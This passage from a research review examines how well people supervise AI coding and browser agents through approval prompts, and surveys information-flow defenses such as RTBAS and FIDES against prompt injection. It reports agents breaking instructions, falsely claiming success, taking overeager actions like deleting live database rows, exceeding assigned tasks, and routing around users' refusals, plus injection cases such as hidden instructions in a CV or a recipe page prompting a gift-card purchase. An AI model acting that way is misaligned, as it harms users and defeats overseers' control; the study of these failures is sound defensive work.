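Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people who approve without reading, or turn the prompts off, may still be supervising the agent.

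Part of this explanation is almost certainly true, since a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it. But interruptions could also increase without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Longer turns would also raise the rate of interruptions per turn. If experienced users interrupted equally often per minute but their turns ran 1.8 times as long, the rate per turn would rise from 5% to about 9%. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

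People seem to interrupt Claude mostly to steer its work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done so.

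A person watching an agent can stop it after ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react. Anthropic examined tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Watching may therefore be enough for most of an agent's work, but asking first matters most for irreversible actions.

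Independent records give the theory less support. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code turns. That rate was stable over eight months, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The study did not follow individuals as they gained experience, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's result.

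Developers kept objecting after the agent had finished, about as often when it had written all the code as when they had shared the work. Reviewing the result is a reasonable form of oversight for code, since people can usually change it before anyone uses it, but it did not make the agents' code as secure as code written by people. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. The agents may have been writing riskier kinds of code, but many problems evidently remained despite the developers' frequent objections.

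Relying on watching an agent is safer if the agent stops when it is unsure. The two studies disagree about how often this happens. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found such pauses in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted.

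*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that people were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns; the same was true of only 9% of ordinary turns. However, the study measured activity by input, so it could not distinguish someone silently watching the screen from someone who was away. It also defined a turn as a stretch of work between human inputs, which almost guarantees that the longest turns contain little human activity.

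Experienced users appear to move from approving steps to correcting the agent's work, but there is much less evidence that they stop dangerous actions in time.

### When agents damage files

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, where oversight had failed or could fail. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm. The others described a working attack or a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

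The researchers identified user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. The failure therefore usually happened because nobody was asked, rather than because somebody read a prompt and made the wrong choice.

Zhong and colleagues argue that people accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a bug report is weak evidence of why someone changed a setting months earlier. The 80 reports also don't establish that automatic approval made harm more likely. They make up 28% of the total, and about the same share of Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began with the checks bypassed. The comparison is very rough, since the reports cover other products and earlier dates, but it shows why the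 number of reports means little without the number of sessions. It is also unclear how many of those 80 users would have refused the harmful action if prompted.

Careful reading may not solve the problem raised in the 31 reports of uninformative prompts. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` names the script but does not show its contents, which the agent may have just written or downloaded from an unknown source. The script may also load other files and behave differently on different computers. To judge the request properly, the user would have to open the script and follow everything it calls, which could take much longer than the 10 seconds assumed in the cost model.

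With some commands, users can tell even less about the effects from the prompt. Developers constantly run `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings. This can happen even if the agent has done nothing wrong, and the prompt would look the same as usual.

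A prompt can also be hard to read because it shows too much. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. Showing the line before and after would have made this one-word change easy to approve. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have allowed similar edits to other files.

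### Code reviewers become more approving

Unlike the approval figures for Claude Code, *Habituation at the Gate* tracks individual people over time. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a project that someone reviews before it is accepted.

The researchers sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups. Approval rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. Inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell 28%. When the researchers compared each person's earlier and later reviews, the rise in approval was smaller but still clear, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

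If agents were writing better code by the end of the period, reviewers should have approved more of it and written fewer comments, since there would have been less to correct. The paper gives particular weight to the finding that the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers often comment to ask for a change, so approvals and comments would tend to move in opposite directions even if reviewers were paying as much attention as before.

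Other checks give more support to the case for habituation. Approval of agents' changes rose while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. However, better agents would produce the same contrast. When the effects of experience and calendar date were estimated separately, experience explained more. That counts only somewhat against a steady improvement in agents' code, because reviewers gain experience as the months pass, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The changes stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approval.

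Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This is the time until the review arrived, not the time spent reading, so the increase probably reflects a growing queue. The study has no measure of code quality, so it can't show how much of the change was habituation. Habituation and better code plausibly both contributed.

Reviewing code also differs from approving a tool call. A code reviewer can see exactly which lines will change, run tests, ask a colleague and answer the next day. Reviewers can also comment without approving the change or requesting revisions, as they did in about half of even the latest reviews. A person facing an approval prompt usually has much less information, and the agent is waiting for an answer. If scrutiny declines under the better conditions of code review, it could well decline faster at an approval prompt, but that is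 a guess based on a different task.

### Why the logs contain no catch rate

A catch rate depends on both the harmful requests that users refused and the ones they allowed. Records of users' objections can supply only part of this information. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's actions. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success. But the researchers counted a failure only if the developer complained about it, so they would have missed an agent copying a password if nobody noticed. About 90% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage.

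Anthropic's collection of 52 real overeager actions has the same limitation. The actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The company can use the collection to test a classifier, but the share that employees refused would not show how often employees catch overeager actions.

Records of damage have the opposite gap, because they leave out the harmful actions that users refused. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is good evidence that harmful actions get past manual approval,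 but it doesn't show how many were refused. Users also chose which mode to use, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap between the two rates. The file reports leave out refusals too, since hardly anyone writes a public complaint about a command they stopped in time.

The logs can't show whether people catch fewer harmful requests as prompts become more frequent, which is the prediction that matters most for safety, or how much expertise helps. Combining the two kinds of record would not solve this, because they cover different users, products and types of harm. Testing these predictions requires planted requests, such as the dangerous command that Anthropic's vendor showed to 1,053 paid testers.

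## Experiments and interviews with people who supervise agents

Of those 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The other experiments on agent approvals are much smaller, so the argument about approval fatigue relies heavily on this figure. The setting probably made testers less careful than they would be with their own files.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

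Anthropic hired professional testers ("paid developers" in its chart caption) through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, and testers had to notice the danger from the command itself.

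Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the best evidence for the cost model's prediction that the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate.

The experiment does not show why the rate falls. Each session had one dangerous command, however many harmless prompts came before it, so testers who had seen more prompts had spent more time on them and had more reason to think that reading them was pointless. Anthropic did not report whether the vendor chose the time of the switch at random. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

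Anthropic also ran its permission classifier on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length. Anthropic reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other two numbers in this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

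The testers would have added very little as a second check. Stopping every command that either the tester or the classifier refused would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment, so the catch rates may overstate how well both distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, and if testers late in a session did the same, a catch rate of 5% would be barely better than refusing at random.

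### Why most testers missed it from the start

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which habituation within the session cannot explain. The fall in the share who did not approve it, from 17% to 5%, has drawn attention to fatigue.

The testers had little to lose, since a command that wiped a test environment would not harm them. Under the cost rule, a person with nothing to lose has no reason to read approval requests. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, small cash bonuses reduced mistakes by 12 to 14 percentage points. An improvement of that size would roughly double the testers' catch rate but still leave it below 30%.

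Testers may also have already been in the habit of approving similar boxes, or have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic called the planted commands "clearly dangerous", but it did not report asking testers afterwards what they thought the commands did, so readers cannot tell whether testers were inattentive or confused.

Finally, nobody had told the testers to expect danger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested people who had much more reason to look for it. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious.

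With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, the volunteers caught 45% of the malicious requests and refused 8% of the harmless ones. They took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Their catch rate was far higher than the testers' 13.6%. This may have been because a much larger share of the requests they saw were malicious, although the people and the tasks also differed.

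More than half of the malicious requests still got through, partly because the prompt left out what the volunteers needed to know. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

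Other volunteers saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They caught 67.5% of malicious requests but took a median of 39 seconds per prompt. The catch rate was 76% with a version that arranged the same facts around the action's consequence, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Better information therefore helps people who are already paying attention, but reviewing 100 prompts at 39 seconds each would take over an hour.

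### Rules written before the work starts

If people judge badly during a task, they might do better by setting limits beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, which the paper calls overreach.

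Yan compared three arrangements. Under per-action approval, 34 people answered a prompt for every action. Under automated review, a model let eight actions run, and 44 people answered prompts for the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third arrangement, 35 people each set their own policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

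People blocked 60% of the overreach under per-action approval, 54% under automated review and 40% under their own policies. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less under their own policies than under per-action approval, and 14.5 points less than under automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

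In their policies, participants mostly deferred decisions to later prompts, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced prompts for 199 of the 245 cases of overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 cases ran under "allow" rules. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it can look cautious. The clearest example is the category for private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". The assistant did not need private information that day, so "never" would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any necessary action. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, since participants did not know in advance what the assistant would need. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

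This explains why so many decisions came back to the participants, but not why they approved more than the other groups did. The table gives the share of prompts they approved for each kind of overreach.

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
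| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about private messages, so those left in that row were more permissive. But this cannot explain all of it, because when every case is counted, including those the rules settled automatically, 60% of the overreach went ahead under the policies, compared with 40% under per-action approval. People who have just written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

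Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among the people recruited earlier, although only 16 of them had written policies.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake. Many people would be happy for an assistant to call the airport to confirm their flight, and that call accounts for much of the approval under every arrangement. Even without it, participants approved less of the overreach under per-action approval (32%) than under their own policies (61%).

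The automated review is also a small test of filtering. The model removed eight necessary actions, which raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%. Under the cost model, people should then read more closely. They did spend about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but the remaining prompts were probably harder. They blocked no more of the overreach than people who saw every action, though that group had only 18 prompts in one short session and may have had time to read them all anyway.

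### What practitioners report

Yan's participants had only just started using their assistant. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents in their work, most of them daily. They then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
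|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Look harder at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
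| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These decisions depended on factors similar to those in the cost rule. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, 82.2% if the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81.3% if the access had clear limits. All three conditions reduce the possible loss. Experience with a tool or its vendor's reputation, which may lower the perceived chance of harm, made 57.0% more willing. Respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%) or do something that did not fit the task (67.3%).

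More than half of the participants would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or to email and other personal information (58.9%), or grant it root privileges, which give control of the whole computer (56.1%). Only 23.4% would never allow deletion. One interviewee was wary of deletion but relied on backups and version history to recover from mistakes.

Approval prompts are only one way practitioners stay in control. About half (50.5%) set limits before the agent starts, 69.2% interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. Many do more than one of these, but 40.2% also let the agent run with little monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with developers, adds planning the work with the agent as another form of oversight.

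Practitioners move between these approaches as circumstances change. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% watched less closely after the agent had done well several times. Deadlines also mattered. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. Another objected that prompts cancelled out the agent's speed because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

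Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. One interviewee, who had at first worried about permissions, said of the repeated requests, "after that, I stopped caring". Software that learned from this person's answers would infer that they wanted such actions to run automatically, when they may only have wanted the prompts to end. Claude Code's offer of a standing permission after repeated approvals has the same weakness, although the user at least has to accept the rule.

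Refusals are ambiguous too. A person who refuses one command may object only to that command, or may not want the agent to pursue the same result by any means. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the survey may over-represent people with strong views about permissions. Respondents also described their own behaviour, so the share who actually read carefully could easily be lower than the 47.7% who say they do.

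### Browser agents and people without special training

Agents that operate a web browser have a different problem, because the pages they visit may be designed to mislead. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with 22 people and 16 websites. Each website contained a dark pattern, a design that pushes people into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could let continue or interrupt to stop the task.

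On 10 of the 16 websites, supervising an agent led to better outcomes than working alone. For example, 80% of participants avoided a harmful default setting when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Supervising led to worse outcomes on two websites, and on the other four, everyone avoided the dark pattern either way.

However, participants had not become better at spotting manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. They often avoided manipulation by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Otherwise they tended to accept the agent's choices, and some looked only at the product it had selected.

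The participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. This fits the prediction that people examine requests more carefully when they are rare and important. But the participants knew researchers were watching, and an hour-long session with a few such requests cannot show how people would respond after months of them.

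*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with a comparable improvement in participants' ability to stop those that still occurred.

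People working without an agent are also an imperfect standard. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 97.4% of a comparison group of 39 people consented to malicious privacy policies. If people seldom read such policies when they fill in a form themselves, they are unlikely to read them when an agent fills it in.

Attackers can also use a hijacked agent to deceive its user, which makes supervision even harder. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best job candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions to the agent. About 39% of the participants worked in technical jobs. Some participants saw a single warning at the start, some saw a reminder with every reply, and others had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

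Afterwards, 8.6% of the people with the single warning said that they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, compared with 20% of those with reminders and 25% of those with interrupting alerts. So three quarters of people reported nothing unusual even when an alert had stopped them at the right moment. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, which makes the exact percentages less certain, but this discrepancy is unlikely to explain the low rates.

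Alerts helped most when checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for travel options whose prices the agent had distorted. People who missed the attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterward, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

### What people say and what they do

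Before the attacks, 76% of participants in the study by Li and colleagues said they often checked an AI's output, and 75% were confident they could spot problems. Neither answer predicted who would notice the attacks. About 8% noticed, whether or not they had said they checked often, and the rate was 8% among the more confident participants and 9% among the less confident.

Confident participants also missed hidden errors in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The agent gave 36 people Python code that was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes had a hidden error that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They seem to have missed the hidden errors because they often ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

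In the earlier interviews by the same researchers, participants disagreed about whether they knew when they had stopped checking. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when busy, they "might not even realize" it was happening. The cost model describes people who decide not to read, so it does not fit those who believe they are still checking.

Better displays can widen the gap between supervisors' confidence and their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display.

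People can also approve a specific action after saying that an assistant should never take it. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things without being asked. Under the policies, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the same person had said should "never" happen, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, since a specific case can look different from a general question. Still, participants reported feeling firmly in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least.

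Professionals' settings may contradict what they say they would allow. Most respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, yet many Claude Code users have a standing permission for an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent read any file the user can read. These are different groups, but some developers probably have standing permissions that allow access they would refuse if asked directly.

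### Expertise, experience and the size of the risk

There is fairly good evidence for the prediction that expertise gives little protection. In the study by Li and colleagues, people with advanced technical skills noticed 6.8% of attacks with the single warning, while everyone else noticed 9.6%. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. These differences are small and may be due to chance, so they are better evidence that expertise failed to help than that it did harm.

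Yan's lay participants blocked 60% of overreach under per-action approval, more than four times the professional testers' catch rate. This does not show that lay people are better reviewers than professionals, because the tasks differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", and more than a third of their prompts were overreach, while the testers had to find one dangerous shell command among routine ones.

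The frequency of bad requests also explains why Yan's participants did not fit the prediction that users approve nearly everything. Under per-action approval, they allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, which came to about 73% of all requests.

The experiments provide less evidence about standing permissions. Yan's participants mostly declined to commit to "allow", but they had no experience with the assistant. The prediction is that people grant more permissions as they gain experience. A third of the practitioners in the survey said they had become less careful over time, which is consistent with that prediction, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to see their rules change.

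The evidence is mixed on whether people examine more serious requests more closely. Yan's participants approved a call to the airport far more readily than a public post, and most practitioners say they look more closely at requests to delete or overwrite files. But participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a medical report as the most dangerous task, and only 7.3% noticed that the agent had produced a distorted one. People can know that a task is risky without knowing which part of it has gone wrong. The testers who approved Anthropic's planted command saw the most serious request of their session in a box that looked the same as all the others.

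## Using information-flow tracking to decide when an agent asks

People may miss one dangerous request among dozens of routine ones, so an agent could ask only about the calls that might be dangerous. One way to identify those calls is taint tracking, which TaintDroid used to follow private data through apps. Since 2024, several research teams have adapted it to decide which tool calls an agent may make without asking.

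Their systems use information-flow control, a set of rules that allow an action, block it or require the user's approval, depending on the labels on the data that influenced it. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, which is roughly what TaintDroid's tags were for. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. Integrity labels matter most for prompt injection, because an attacker has to put the hidden instructions in data the agent will read.

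### A purchase and a calendar entry

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an agent to look up recipes for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. Suppose the user also wants "Bake lamingtons" on Saturday's calendar.

1. The request comes from the user, so the system labels it trusted.
2. The agent asks to create the calendar entry. Everything behind this call came from the user, so it runs without a question.
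3. The agent fetches a recipe page. The system labels the text untrusted, because whoever runs the website could have written anything there.
4. The agent picks cocoa powder, icing sugar and desiccated coconut from the page and asks to buy them. The rule for purchases requires trusted data, so the system halts the call and asks the user.

The recipe is harmless, and the user should approve the purchase. But if the page had contained a hidden instruction to buy a gift card, that purchase would have carried the same label and triggered the same question. The system only has to track where the data came from, so it can flag the purchase without recognising the attack.

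### Label creep in a language model

Now suppose the agent had fetched the recipe before creating the calendar entry. The web page would have been in the model's input when it wrote the entry. TaintDroid could follow data through an app one instruction at a time, but a language model has no such visible steps, and any part of its input may affect any part of its output. The cautious rule is therefore to give the output every label found in the input:

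label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

If the input contains the user's request, with no warning labels, and a web page labelled "untrusted", the output is untrusted. If the agent then reads a bank statement labelled "private", everything it writes afterwards is both untrusted and private. When labels list permitted readers, the combined label keeps only the readers who appear on every list. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

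Under this rule, labels can only become more restrictive as a session goes on, as *APPA* (2026) formally states. The calendar entry would now trigger a question, and so would every later call that requires trusted data. The same problem, label creep, led TaintDroid's developers to stop labelling one of the phone's identifiers. Christodorescu and colleagues call it "label explosion" and consider precise tracking through language models an open problem.

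Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested the union rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. When they applied it to an ordinary agent and blocked every call that broke the policy, the agent completed less than half as many tasks as before in three of the four settings. A system that asked the user instead of blocking would have turned many of those failures into prompts.

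### Hiding what the next step does not need

RTBAS tries to limit label creep by working out which parts of the history matter. It divides the history into regions, such as the user's request or the body of an email, each with its own label. Before the agent acts, a screener selects the regions relevant to the next step. RTBAS combines their labels and hides any region whose label is more restrictive than the result. The model then requests a tool call based on the remaining regions, and RTBAS asks the user only if the combined label breaks the rule for that tool.

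For the calendar entry, the screener should select only the user's request. RTBAS would then hide the recipe page, and the call would run without a prompt. For the purchase, the page is relevant, so it stays visible and RTBAS prompts the user to confirm.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to judge which parts of the input matter, and the other uses a small model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part influenced the output. The system can be secure without a perfect screener, because text the model doesn't see can't influence it. A screening mistake may hide something the task needs or make the agent ask an unnecessary question.

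In 629 tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One injection fell outside the policy because it was in text supposedly written by the user, which the researchers had labelled trusted. Compared with an undefended agent under attack, RTBAS lost less than 1% of completed tasks with the judge model and 3% with attention scores. Without attacks, it lost 10% and 7.4%, respectively. It did worst on Slack tasks, completing only 22% and 33% of them. Many of these tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it.

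In these tests, RTBAS skipped any call that needed confirmation, so the results do not show how often it would interrupt someone. The researchers counted confirmation requests in a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card.

| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks where it should have asked but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 29.7% | 0% |
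| Never ask, hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS with a judge model | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The judge model reduced the number of tasks with an unnecessary question from 11 to three, but it also led RTBAS to miss a necessary question in four tasks. Those four tasks should not have leaked anything, because RTBAS hides the data it leaves out of the label, but the user lost the chance to decide. The test is small, and the same team wrote the tasks and judged which calls needed a question.

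Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a related method in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. It identifies the inputs that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those inputs alone, and gives it only their labels. They found that in more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, this method produced a less restrictive label than asking the model to predict one.

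A less restrictive label saves the user a question only if the old label would have triggered one, and the 85% figure does not measure how often that happens. Zhong, Chen and colleagues estimate that even an optimised version of the method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of labels. They also point out that the method has no step for checking a tool call or asking the user.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

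Costa and colleagues took another approach with FIDES, a system that lets an agent handle untrusted data without showing it to the model that chooses the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

FIDES fetches the emails but stores their text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The planner calls a second, quarantined model to summarise the text. That model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it send or delete anything. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, and the planner makes a call to send its contents to the colleague. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both came from the user's request, so the call can run without the user's confirmation.

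An attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by instructing the quarantined model to leave it empty. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but that would block this task.

Some plans depend on what the data contains, as when a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if any email requests one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "true" or "false", which leaves an attacker one bit of influence over the plan. A policy may allow that risk, since one bit cannot carry a new instruction. The planner can read the full text if necessary, but its later calls then carry the untrusted label.

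The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks the agents completed without an attack, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, union rule enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered a good part of the loss except in travel, where many tools could run on untrusted data as long as no private data leaked. The model often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

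When Costa and colleagues planted attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. Hiding data reduced that to 21, and enforcing the policy reduced it to zero for every agent they tested. That last result depends partly on ideal labelling, because they marked a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, and nobody has a list of such fields outside a benchmark.

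In these tests, FIDES blocked any call that broke the policy instead of asking a human to approve it, which left some tasks unfinished. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A person might have approved those payments if asked.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, it derives the plan from the user's trusted request and runs it with a custom interpreter that keeps untrusted data from changing the order of steps. The plan is written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the interpreter labels inputs by origin and checks each tool call as it runs, but warns that Python's flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

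CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, so it does poorly when a task changes unexpectedly. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan. The original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES counted the tasks each system could finish without human help, so neither reports a number of approvals.

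Even with labels and hidden variables, FIDES, like TaintDroid, does not track information that leaks through choices, such as whether the agent sends a message at all. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by giving each step inside a conditional branch the labels of the data that decided the branch. More steps then carry restrictive labels, so more calls may need approval.

### Counting the approvals that remain

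Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that evaluations like these miss the main benefit of information-flow control. Real agents already ask before many consequential actions, so a system that asks fewer questions may be useful even if it completes no more tasks.

They describe autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while staying secure. In practice they measure it in two ways, both based on *v*, the number of calls in a task that break the policy and therefore need approval. The first is the approval load, which is the sum of *v* over all completed tasks. The second is the share of tasks the agent completes with *v* no greater than some limit, such as zero.

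They also built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Prudentia's model knows the policies and labels, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. Before reading a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it intends to make next. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
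|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Union rule, asks when a call breaks the policy | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
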